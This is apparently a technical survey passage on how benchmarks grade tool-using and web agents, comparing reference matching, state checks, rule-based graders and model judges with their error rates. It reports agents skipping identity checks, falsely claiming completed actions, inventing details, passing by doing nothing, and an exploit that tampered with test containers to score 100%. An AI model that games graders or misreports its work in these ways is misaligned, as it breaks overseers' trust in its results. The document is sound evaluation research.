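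| Run | Correct? | Required writes only | Required writes and identity condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| B | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| C | No | Fail | Fail |
| D | No | Fail | Fail |
| E | No | Pass | Fail |

The identity condition isn't enough on its own, because an agent that makes no calls satisfies it. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, ran into this problem when they tested whether every name, file path and number in an agent's answer appeared in some tool result. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. When they told models to either answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but for the larger models most of the increase came from refusals.

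Elkoussy and Perez also show that how often a model gives the correct answer can differ widely from how well it follows the required procedure. They tested seven models on artificial workflows that restricted which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B passed 69% of those checks and gave the correct answer 43% of the time.

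Some of those order violations may be harmless, however, because a program derived each task's conditions, including the overall order of calls, from one generated solution. Such conditions can bring back the strictness of reference matching unless someone removes those the task doesn't need.

Their compliance score is the weighted share of conditions that a run satisfies. If the identity condition and the two writes had equal weights, runs D and E would each score two thirds. A developer who can't tolerate a skipped identity check should make it an automatic failure, as ToolSandbox does with forbidden events.

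*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) sets conditions on the evidence behind an answer. A "contract" for each task specifies what the agent must check and which records it may use, and the agent can take any route within those limits. In one test, the agent had to determine whether a human resources employee could have known about a certain discussion. It opened meeting transcripts that the employee was not allowed to see in that role, and the grader flagged seven violations.

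In another test, the agent denied that a web page existed without opening it. Two judge models scored the answer 0.85 and 0.9 out of 1, while GroundEval scored it 0.19. The gap overstates GroundEval's advantage, because the judges were given only the question and the answer and couldn't tell what the agent had opened. A grader with the correct answer would also have marked the run as a failure. Flynt tested one model on 96 questions about an invented company and didn't compare the grades with human verdicts, so GroundEval's error rates are unknown.

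A program can test a condition only if the record contains the relevant event. τ-bench requires the customer's consent before a write, but none of its 26 tools records consent. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) searched 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs and found explicit permission in a customer's message before the write in 52.5% of them. About 11% of the runs contained no write and so needed no consent; excluding them raises the share to about 59%. Some of the remaining runs may also have included consent, since customers can agree in words that a search misses. The paper proposes logging an approval ID with each event, so that a program could look up consent without interpreting the customer's messages.

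### The cost of writing requirements and the risk of omitting one

Specifying required actions and conditions takes more work than recording one successful run. Lu and colleagues say that writing milestones requires deep knowledge of the tools and many iterations. One expert wrote ToolSandbox's tasks and milestones, a second tried to complete the tasks as if they were the agent, and the team then ran at least four rounds of tests with several models. Independent annotators reviewed Gaia2's tasks over multiple rounds. Meta also built an editor for drawing the dependency graphs, which made annotation about five times faster.

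Reusing requirements across tasks reduces the work needed for each one. ToolSandbox reuses its milestones for reworded versions of the same request. The shop's identity condition comes from its policy, so the developer can write it once and apply it to every task, but each task still needs its own list of writes.

Software can also draft the requirements. Shi and colleagues had a model propose several milestone graphs for each ToolSandbox task and kept the milestones that appeared in most of them. The resulting drafts included 82% of the required tool operations and 75% of the forbidden events in the experts' graphs. About 16% of the operations in the drafts were not in the experts' graphs. Grading with these drafts would therefore probably pass some runs that should fail and fail some that should pass.

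Missing requirements are harder to notice than unnecessary ones, because they let bad runs pass and people rarely investigate passing runs. An unnecessary requirement makes good runs fail, and someone who investigates those failures will eventually find it. The risk of overlooking a missing requirement is greatest for rules that agents usually follow without prompting, because nothing in ordinary runs suggests that the check is missing.

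Flynt's GroundEval drafts the contract from an agent's actions during a task, and a person then corrects the draft. Flynt acknowledges that if the agent never checked a precondition, the contract will omit it unless the reviewer adds it. A draft based on run E, for example, would omit the identity check. Elkoussy and Perez do not determine how mistakes in the conditions affect the scores.

A developer can look for missing requirements by writing faulty runs on purpose, as Meta did when it altered its references. For the shop, the developer could take run A and break one rule at a time, by using a wrong address, leaving out a cancellation, skipping an identity check or cancelling an extra order. Any faulty run that passes points to a missing requirement. This method finds only the gaps that someone thinks to test, so people who know the shop's policy should help choose the faults.

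## Checking the final state

All the graders so far use the record of the run. A final-state check checks the environment instead, so the developer doesn't have to decide which calls were necessary. The grader needs a database or file system that it can inspect after the run and reset before the next one. The developer can either build the correct final database and compare all of it with the agent's, or write conditions on only the fields that matter.

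### Comparing whole databases

τ-bench compares whole databases. Each task comes with a list of reference writes $a_1,\dots,a_m$, and applying them to the starting state $s_0$ gives the goal state $s^*$. With $T(s,a)$ again standing for the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$,

$$s_i=T(s_{i-1},a_i),\qquad s^*=s_m.$$

A run passes this part of the grading only if its final state is identical to the goal state $s^*$. The tools are deterministic, so replaying the same writes always produces the same goal state.

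Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something. In one task from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. A run passes if the correct return is its only change to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that swapped the two amounts would also pass.

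The final-state check doesn't depend on the route to the goal state, so run B passes. The corrected version of run C also passes if the database keeps no history of addresses, but the ARE Verifier would reject it. A run in which the agent enters the right address and then overwrites it with a wrong one fails, although it would pass under ToolSandbox's milestones.

The check still depends on a reference because, as Keren and colleagues point out, a reference sequence of calls produces the goal state. A mistake in that sequence becomes a mistake in the goal, and if a request has two acceptable outcomes, the check accepts only one. Yao and colleagues address the second problem by giving the simulated customer instructions that allow only one outcome under the policy. If the instructions didn't name a payment method, for example, the customer might choose a different card each time, and the final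 databases would differ. The team ran an agent on each draft task, looked for ambiguities in its runs and revised the instructions until none remained. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates.

Real customers are less precise. Someone who asks for "a cheap replacement" might be happy with either of two items, but the comparison would fail an agent that picked the one missing from the expected final state.

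Comparing everything also rejects differences that don't matter. Suppose cancel_order stores a reason, and the reference has "no longer needed" where the agent writes "changed her mind". The order is cancelled either way, but the databases differ. The same happens if the agent adds a helpful note to the customer's file. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out a legitimate alternative. A check written in ordinary language accepted the alternative, while the database comparison failed it for making any change. Vaghasiya and colleagues audited 496 tasks and also found brittle state comparison among the faults.

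### Writing conditions on the fields that matter

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, use conditions for their telecom tasks, in which the agent helps a customer repair a phone connection. The simulated customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode. Each small problem comes with functions that create it, functions that solve it and functions that test the final state, for example by checking that the phone's service status is "connected". If $g_1,\dots,g_m$ are the tests for a task and $s_f$ is the run's final state, the run passes when

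$$g_1(s_f)\wedge g_2(s_f)\wedge\dots\wedge g_m(s_f).$$

The solution functions show that the task is solvable. A program confirms that the tests pass only after all the solution steps have run. Combining problems from 15 groups yields 2,285 tasks, each with its tests already written.

The shop needs two conditions: W1 has the new address, and W2 is cancelled. The stored reason no longer matters, and neither does the note. But an agent that also cancels W3 now passes. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, tests for unintended changes as well as for completion, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). The shop could do the same by listing the fields $F$ that a correct run may change, and requiring everything else to stay as it was:

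$$s_f(x)=s_0(x)\quad\text{for every field } x\notin F.$$

The hard part is then choosing $F$. If the developer leaves the notes field out of $F$, a run that adds the helpful note fails again. If $F$ includes the status of every order, a run that cancels W3 passes.

Conditions can also test the wrong thing. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the graders of several benchmarks, including Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate grading program for each task. The program for one data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks. The team ran counterexamples and confirmed that the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. Most of the suspected faults made the grader too lenient.

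A state check is also only as reliable as the environment it inspects. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving a single task. The official graders ran their tests in a container that the agent could modify, and used the output without verifying it. To prevent this, the tests need to run somewhere the agent can't access.

### BFCL's comparison after every turn

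The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has a multi-turn part with 800 items, each with a scripted user and one reference trajectory. Its grader maintains two copies of the environment, one for the agent and one for the reference, and compares them throughout the conversation. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, describe how it treats each turn:

1. If the reference makes no calls on this turn, the grader skips it.
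2. If the reference makes calls and the agent makes none, the item fails.
3. Otherwise, the two environments must be in the same state.
4. Every result that the reference's calls returned must be among the results that the agent has obtained so far.

An item passes only if it fails on none of its turns. The fourth rule brings back much of the strictness of reference matching. Run B never calls get_order, so it never obtains the results that A's lookups returned, and it fails. Run E fails because it lacks the result of verify_identity. If the customer makes both requests in one message and no other call returns the same results, the verdicts are:

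| Run | Correct? | Whole final database | Two conditions | BFCL's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| D | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| E | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Comparing states after every turn can also fail an agent for finishing some work one turn earlier than scripted. Its state doesn't match at that turn, even if everything matches at the end.

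The first rule causes a different problem. Two of BFCL's four categories remove a tool or a piece of information from one turn, such as the name of the stock that the user wants to buy. The agent is supposed to ask for what is missing, so the reference contains no calls for that turn, and the grader skips the turn that the item was designed to test. The agent gets no credit for asking and no penalty on that turn for guessing, though a wrong guess may make the state incorrect later. The scripted user supplies the missing information on the next turn but can't answer questions, so an agent that asks another question before placing the order makes no call and fails under the second rule. BFCL did check the skipped turn for eight days in 2024. Its developers then removed the check and said they would assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the information.

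Liu and Han found a way to measure the missing decision with BFCL's own items. Each incomplete item is a copy of a complete one, so the same request appears once with the information and once without it. On the complete version, the agent should make a call that changes the environment. On the incomplete version, it should hold back. Their measure is

$$\text{decision accuracy}=\tfrac12\big(P(\text{acts}\mid\text{complete})+P(\text{holds back}\mid\text{incomplete})\big),$$

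which is 50% for an agent that always acts and for one that never does.

They applied it to seven models on 223 pairs. GPT-5.4 had the highest decision accuracy, at 80.7%. It acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. On BFCL's official score for the same incomplete items, it ranked sixth, with 32.7%. Qwen3.6-27B, which ranked first on the official score, was fifth in decision accuracy, with 77.1%.

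The new ranking is not very firm, since the models in second to sixth place are within 2.7 points of one another and GPT-5.4 led in only 78% of the resampled data sets. The mismatch with the official score is much clearer. Models that held back mostly seem not to have been stalling, since a judge model found that 86.5% of their replies in those cases asked for the missing information or reported that the tool was unavailable.

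Liu and Han then instructed GPT-5.4 to act and not ask questions. It acted more often on both kinds of request, but its decision accuracy changed by only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Its official score rose by 13.5 and 16 points in the two incomplete categories and by 23.5 points on the matching complete items. Giving Gemma-4-31B the opposite instruction improved its decision accuracy by 4.5 points, but its official score fell in three categories and rose by half a point in the fourth.

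Some of GPT-5.4's gain was probably deserved. In about 55% of the items that went from fail to pass, the original agent had asked for information, received it and later stopped making calls. A user would want the agent to continue in those cases. But a developer who tuned an agent to this score would not learn whether it asks when it should.

### Passing by doing nothing

When the correct outcome is to change nothing, an agent can pass a final-state check by doing nothing. Customer-service benchmarks contain many such tasks because they test whether an agent refuses requests the policy forbids. In section 1, for example, an agent passed without starting the returns the customer wanted.

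Zhang and colleagues measured how often this can happen in τ²-bench. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks, they altered the reference actions to produce an empty run, runs with one step missing or one argument slightly wrong, and harmless variants that should still pass. On 89 tasks, the official grader gave every variant the right verdict. On 33, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one faulty variant, and it caught on average only 53% of each task's faulty variants.

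On the remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline domain, the reference changes nothing in the database, so the empty run passes the comparison. One of these tasks also requires certain information in the agent's messages, but an agent that does nothing gets full marks on the other 23. τ²-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. If it still does, such an agent would score 46% in the domain. For a rough comparison, Cao and colleagues measured success rates of 40% for Mistral-Large-3 and 48% for Kimi-K2-Thinking on τ-bench's airline tasks.

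On tasks where the agent should refuse, a final-state check would also give credit to an agent that did nothing because it crashed, misunderstood the request or gave up.

The official grader rejected none of the harmless variants. This is weak evidence that it avoids false rejections, because a typical harmless variant adds a read, which doesn't change the database. The result doesn't show how the grader treats a harmless write.

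A benchmark's designers could limit the credit an agent gets for doing nothing by pairing each request it should refuse with a nearly identical one it should carry out, as Liu and Han did. An agent that does nothing would then pass at most half of the tasks. The designers could also require the agent to look up the reservation before refusing, using a condition on the record like those in section 3.

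### Correct results reached by breaking rules

Run E passes both kinds of final-state check even though the agent skipped the identity check. Cao and colleagues found many rule-breaking runs among τ-bench's official successes (section 1). Their method identifies the kinds of violations and measures how much they affect a benchmark's scores.

They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then judged each run with the policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript in front of it. A success counted in the stricter score only if the answer to all six of these questions was yes:

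- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Were its statements about the policy accurate?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did the data it reported match the tool results?
- Did it respect the customer's stated preferences?
- Did it answer every direct question or explain why it couldn't?

The success rates fell as follows:

| Model | Retail, official | Retail, with all six | Airline, official | Airline, with all six |
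|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 was seven points ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking on the official score but eleven points behind on the stricter one. Reliability, measured as the share of tasks a model completed on all four attempts, fell even further. GPT-5's share in retail dropped from 58% on the official score to 24% when the six questions counted. For the other two models, the stricter figure was 3–4%.

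In the airline domain, forbidden actions like the one in run E made up only 24–35% of each model's violations. False statements about the policy or the data were at least as common. Mistral-Large-3, for example, made arithmetic errors in refunds and invented flight details. Such statements can harm customers, but under the stricter score a misquoted rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised cancellation does, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

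Requiring six favourable answers also gives the judge six chances to fail a faultless run by mistake. If each question had an independent 3% chance of a wrong "no", a faultless run would fail with probability $1-0.97^6$, or about 17%. The researchers read all the flagged airline successes, and their findings suggest that false alarms were much rarer than that. They didn't read all the flagged retail successes, so the reversed ranking depends on GPT-5's judgement and on spot checks, which confirmed about 89% of 150 sampled verdicts.

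Some successes were accidental, because the simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out. If the action would have been a mistake, the agent could pass because the database was unchanged.

An agent can also reach the correct final state even though some of its calls failed. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed runs on 200 BFCL tasks call by call. One GPT-5.4 agent, following an unchecked plan, succeeded on 94% of the tasks, but the environment could execute every call in only 47% of its runs. At least half of its successes therefore included a failed call. This is less serious than skipping an identity check, because a failed call usually changes nothing, but it matters when attempts cost money or lock an account.

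A developer can let a final-state check detect violations of some procedural rules by changing the environment, for example so that it records a required step. In one τ²-bench banking task, the agent has to log that it verified the customer, and the official grader fails a run without the log entry. If verify_identity left a similar entry in the shop's database, run E would end in a different state from run A. The entry would need a time stamp to show that the check came first.

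The tools can also enforce the rule. τ-bench's tools return an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The shop's update_address could likewise return an error unless an identity check has succeeded, which would make run E impossible. This is the safer design for a real shop, but the test would no longer show whether the agent follows the rule on its own.

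### Checks written without a reference solution

Most tasks collected from real use come with neither a reference solution nor a list of conditions. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas to write the check automatically. (Tool-Veritas, from Vaghasiya and colleagues, is an unrelated system.) Veritas uses a coding agent, a model with software for reading files and for writing and running programs. The agent is given the task and the starting state, but no reference solution, official tests or runs to be graded. It then writes a grading program. On τ²-bench, this program later receives a run's messages and tool calls, along with the database from before and after the run.

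Zhang and colleagues give the coding agent a list of the evidence that the grading program will receive. They also give it a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, because a task description rarely states every rule that applies. Finally, they give it nine principles, including to check outcomes instead of implementation details and to make each check as loose as it can be while still able to separate correct outcomes from incorrect ones.

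When the database shows whether a requirement was met, the grader relies on it over the agent's messages. In run D, the grader ignores the agent's claim that both changes are done because W2 is still active. In the banking task with the verification log, Zhang and colleagues removed the logging call from a successful run. A grading program written by an ordinary coding agent still passed the run because the customer had given her date of birth in the conversation. Veritas's program checked for the log entry and failed the run. If no available evidence can show whether the agent met a requirement, Veritas is instructed to declare the requirement unchecked rather than invent a test for it.

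Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary coding agents, all using the model GLM-5.2. The table shows how well each agent's verdicts agreed with the benchmarks' own, measured by Cohen's kappa. Missing verdicts count as wrong. SWE-bench Verified covers repairs to real software projects, Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, and TB-Science covers similar work in the sciences.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best ordinary coding agent |
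|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Veritas's lead of about 0.06 on τ²-bench is not convincing by itself, because two runs of the runner-up, Claude Code, differed by 0.08 and the team developed Veritas partly on these tasks. Adding the same three things to Claude Code lowered its kappa on τ²-bench from 0.73 to 0.69 but raised it from 0.24 to 0.59 on Terminal-Bench, which is a fairer test because the team didn't use it for development. Much of that gain came from Claude Code delivering grading programs that it had previously failed to deliver.

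The generated programs err mainly by rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's programs rejected 97% of the empty runs and 89% of the solutions that the team had successfully broken, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Missing verdicts explain little of this low acceptance rate, since only 7 of 189 solutions lacked one.

In one airline task, a customer with silver membership was entitled to one free bag, and the agent correctly booked it. Claude Code had never seen the airline's policy, so it wrote a grading program that checked for a booking with no bags and wrongly failed the run. With the three additions, it found the membership rule in the library and accepted the booking. A shop could give the coding agent its policy, which should prevent some of these errors. That would help less on the Terminal-Bench task where other coding agents guessed the exact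 answer incorrectly and so rejected the reference solution.

A program can sometimes avoid guessing by creating a test with a known answer. One TB-Science task asks for a method that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files include a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. An ordinary coding agent's program checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. Veritas's program simulated damage at three chosen points and required an answer within 3 cm of each. The placeholder failed this test, and the reference solution passed.

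### Tasks that leave no state to inspect

A developer who tests an agent on a live airline website can't read the airline's database or reset it after each booking. The reservation page shows part of the final state, but real bookings cost money, and flights and prices change between tests.

Other tasks don't change any state. If a customer asks whether to return an item or exchange it, the database is the same whether the agent's advice is good or bad. A research question produces only an answer, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Even when a shop task does change the database, the final state can be correct although the agent misinformed the customer.

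Searching the agent's messages for required text, as τ-bench does, works best for a number or a code with only one likely spelling. It doesn't check whether an explanation is correct. MCP-Atlas, another tool-use benchmark, gives a model judge a list of claims that a correct answer should contain. The judge can recognise different wordings, but not reliably. When Zhang and colleagues gave it identical input twice, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks, and it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference on 47.

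## Judging a run without a reference

A reference-free judge needs only the task and the record of a run, so a developer can use one to grade a run on a live airline website or a conversation that changed nothing. The developer still has to choose what information to give the judge, which criteria it should apply, and how to convert its answers into a pass or a fail.

### What the judge sees

The simplest judge gets only the request and the agent's final answer. It would probably pass run D, because the agent tells the customer that both changes are done. A judge that also gets the tool calls and their results can detect the failure, because none of the calls cancels W2.

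Web agents leave much longer records. Each page the agent visits produces a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's links, buttons and fields. Some runs exceed a hundred screenshots, so the developer has to shorten the record. Lù and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- Agent Eval Refine gives the judge the agent's actions and stated reasoning, plus the last page, either as a screenshot or as a caption written by another model.
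- NNetNav has one model describe what changed from each page to the next. The judge reads these descriptions and rates the run from 1 to 5, and a 4 or a 5 is a pass.
- The team's own simplified judge gets the last page as a screenshot or an accessibility tree, with no second model to prepare it.

Giving the judge more input didn't reliably make its verdicts more precise. With GPT-4o mini as the simplified judge, verdict precision was 64.5% with the screenshot, 61.5% with the accessibility tree and 62.1% with both. It was still 60.7% with neither, which suggests that the judge based most of its verdicts on the agent's own account of the run.

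The last page can also omit important evidence, such as a price filter the agent set ten pages earlier. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a judge called WebJudge to keep such evidence. It first lists the key points the task requires. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and discards those below a threshold. Finally, it judges the run using the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions.

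WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because agents often claim things there that never happened. This should help with runs like D. But it also means WebJudge can't check whether the agent gave the user the right information, unless that information appears elsewhere in the record.

Selecting screenshots made the most difference on long runs. Xue and colleagues graded runs by OpenAI's web agent Operator using WebJudge, which selects screenshots, and two other judges, one that sees every screenshot and one that sees only the last. As the runs got longer, the other two judges agreed with people much less often, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 actions.

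### Where the criteria come from

A judge can use a general prompt that asks only whether the agent achieved the goal. It can also apply a fixed list of questions to every task, like the six that Cao and colleagues used on τ-bench. A third option is to have a model write separate criteria for each task, like WebJudge's key points.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge called the Universal Verifier that writes a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) for each task. They estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement in the judge's agreement with people.

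They found several faults in rubrics that models write. The most relevant to valid alternatives is adding a requirement that the task never stated. If a rubric for the shop task included "opens each order before changing it", run B would lose points for the same reason it fails reference matching. A model that writes the rubric and scores the run in one step also tends to fit the criteria to whatever the agent did. The Universal Verifier therefore writes the rubric from the task alone, before it reads the run.

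Overlapping criteria are another problem because they can penalize one mistake several times. If an agent picks the wrong product, it may lose points under a careless rubric for the product, then again for its price and its size. The Universal Verifier is designed to write independent criteria, so that the agent loses points only once for each mistake. It also marks some criteria as conditional. If a customer asks the shop to cancel order W2, or to start a return if it has already shipped, only one of the cancellation and return criteria should count.

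### From criteria to a verdict

The Universal Verifier gives two grades. Its process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

$$r_{\text{process}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}\text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i\in A}\text{points available}_i},$$

where $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. Its outcome grade is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it has no password for can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

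To find the evidence, the verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the top few for each criterion. It scores the rubric once from the actions alone and again with the screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent claims. A separate pass looks for harmful actions that nobody requested, so it could catch an agent that cancels W3 without the developer listing forbidden events in advance. Because repeated gradings can differ, the verifier can run the scoring several times and take the median process score and the majority outcome.

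Run E skips the identity check but can still pass both the process and outcome grades. Suppose the rubric gives 2 points for the identity check, 3 for the new address, 3 for the cancellation and 2 for an accurate report to the customer. E scores 0.8, the threshold at which Rosset and colleagues count their annotators' scores as a process success. An outcome grade from the user's point of view also tends to miss the skipped check, because the customer gets both changes and the check protects the shop and its other customers. To catch the violation, the grader would have to treat a skipped check as an automatic failure, as in section 3.

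### Why a judge can accept run B

A judge's instructions don't have to mention get_order. The judge can check whether the agent had enough information about both orders before changing them, which the result of list_orders can provide as well as two separate lookups. The judge can also determine that the sequence of the two writes doesn't matter, even if nobody has drawn a dependency graph.

To reach the right verdict on each run, however, the judge needs different parts of the record and some knowledge from outside it:

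| Run | Right verdict | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | The request, the policy, and the calls with their results |
| B | Pass | The same, including what list_orders returned about each order |
| C | Fail | The address the customer gave and the arguments of update_address |
| D | Fail | The calls or the database, as well as the agent's closing message |
| E | Fail | The shop's policy and a complete list of calls |

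Without the policy, a judge has no particular reason to fail E. It might also fail B if it assumes the shop wants agents to open each order. So a developer who leaves out the reference must still state the requirements, but can do so in words.

### A test on valid alternatives

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether judges accept solutions that differ from a reference. The benchmark grades plans instead of runs, so a model writes down the tool calls it would make without executing them. The judge gets the task, the tools and one expert solution, and is told to check whether the plan would work and ignore whether it resembles the expert's. A plan counts as having a logic error only if it contains a real defect, such as a step that uses a result the agent doesn't have yet.

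The researchers labelled 720 plans and found 54 that were correct but differed from the reference. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 50 of these 54 (92.6%), GPT-5 accepted 52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 51. Gemini 3 Pro also accepted 98.1% of 213 correct plans that followed the reference, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on 92.2% of all 720 plans.

With only 54 plans, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's result runs from about 82% to 97%, so the judge could be rejecting anywhere from one valid alternative in thirty to one in six. Because all the plans were correct, the test also measures only false rejections, and a judge that passed everything would score 100%.

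More importantly, this judge could see the reference. Sun and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Pro without it on the same 720 plans. Their precision and recall figures imply these counts:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Agreement | False acceptances | False rejections | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the reference | 92.2% | 44 of 307 bad plans | 12 of 413 good plans | 0.84 |
| Without the reference | 80.8% | 96 of 307 bad plans | 42 of 413 good plans | 0.60 |

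Removing the reference more than doubled false acceptances and more than tripled false rejections. Seeing one good solution seems to help a judge even when the judge can accept other solutions, perhaps because it shows which facts and tools the task depends on. A judge with no reference would probably accept fewer than 92.6% of valid alternatives.

It isn't obvious how this carries over to executed runs. A run includes tool results, so the judge doesn't have to predict whether a step will work. But a run is also longer and contains the agent's own claims about what it did.

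### Judges and fixed rules on the same web runs

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on their expert-labelled web runs, which came from four agents on five benchmarks. The table compares three of those judges with the rule-based checks from section 1.

| Grader | Verdict precision | Verdict recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Simplified judge, GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
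| Simplified judge, Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% |

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. The rules, by contrast, failed some successful runs. In one WebArena task, the rule failed an agent that gave the correct answer, "Acadia National Park", in a full sentence.

The two figures also determine how far a grader's overall score is off. The reported success rate is the share of runs the grader passes, so

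$$\frac{\text{reported success rate}}{\text{true success rate}}=\frac{TP+FP}{TP+FN}=\frac{\text{verdict recall}}{\text{verdict precision}}.$$

Over all the runs, the rules gave a success rate 0.67 times the true rate, and the GPT-4o judge gave one 1.19 times the true rate.

These errors didn't fall evenly on the agents. On WebArena, the success rates were:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Fixed rules |
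|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic graders put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. The percentages imply about 78 runs per agent, so Qwen2.5-VL's lead under each grader is only two or three runs. Still, the judge overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and GPT-4o by only 8. The judge did better on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images: it ranked GPT-4o first, as the experts did, while the rules ranked Claude first.

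The judge wrongly passed some runs because it missed a detail in the request. In one, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the right cereal and put it in the cart but stopped without buying it, and the judge still passed the run. In other cases, the judge accepted the agent's stated reasoning as true.

### What a small gap in success rates can hide

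WebJudge came closer to the success rates based on human labels. Xue and colleagues had people label the runs of six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the labels on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates for the agents differed from the human-labeled ones by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Using GPT-4o, it agreed on 83.6% of runs, and the average difference was 7.8 points.

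A judge can estimate an agent's success rate accurately and still misgrade many runs, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. Human graders found that an agent called SeeAct succeeded on 30.7% of 300 tasks, and WebJudge with o4-mini put the rate at 30.0%. But WebJudge agreed with the human graders on only 85.3% of the runs. It wrongly passed about 21 runs, nearly a quarter of all those it passed, and wrongly failed about 23.

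WebJudge's results on the runs from Lù and colleagues show the same split between the two measures:

| Grader | Verdict precision | Average gap to experts' success rates, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 9.8 |
| Simplified judge, GPT-4o | 69.8% | 8.1 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 73.7% | 5.9 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0% | 10.5 |

Changing the judge's model from GPT-4o to o4-mini raised precision by eight points but nearly doubled the gap, because it rejected many more successes. On WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks, the o4-mini judge gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 3.5%, compared with 18.4% from the experts, so judges can also understate success. A developer who wants clean training data might prefer the o4-mini judge, but GPT-4o would be better for measuring how often an agent succeeds.

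### The Universal Verifier against human labels

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with WebJudge and with the judge from WebVoyager, an older web benchmark. They used two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators from an outside company, Browserbase, labelled another 106.

The in-house results look best. Cohen's kappa for the outcome was 0.64, and the verifier passed only 1% of the failures. But the team used this set while developing the verifier, so the outside set is the fairer test:

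| Judge and model | Kappa | Failures it passed | Successes it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

Giving WebJudge the newer model closed only a small part of its gap with the Universal Verifier, which supports the claim that a judge's design matters more than its model. Almost all of the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from fewer false acceptances. It still rejected nearly a third of the runs that people considered successful, so it is far from solving the problem of rejecting valid alternatives.

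Even a verifier that passes only 8% of failed runs can produce many wrong passes when successes are rare. The reported figures imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded. The verifier would then have passed about 12 of those and about 7 of the 89 failures, so a little over 60% of its passes would have been correct. A developer using it to collect successful runs from a weak agent would still need to check the runs it passed.

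Agreement on process was lower, with a kappa of 0.43 on the outside set. But the verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Kappas between annotators ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 on outcome and from 0.36 to 0.45 on process. This is a good result for the verifier, though it partly reflects how hard the runs are to label. The annotators didn't see the verifier's scores, but they used its rubric, which may have brought their judgements closer to its own.

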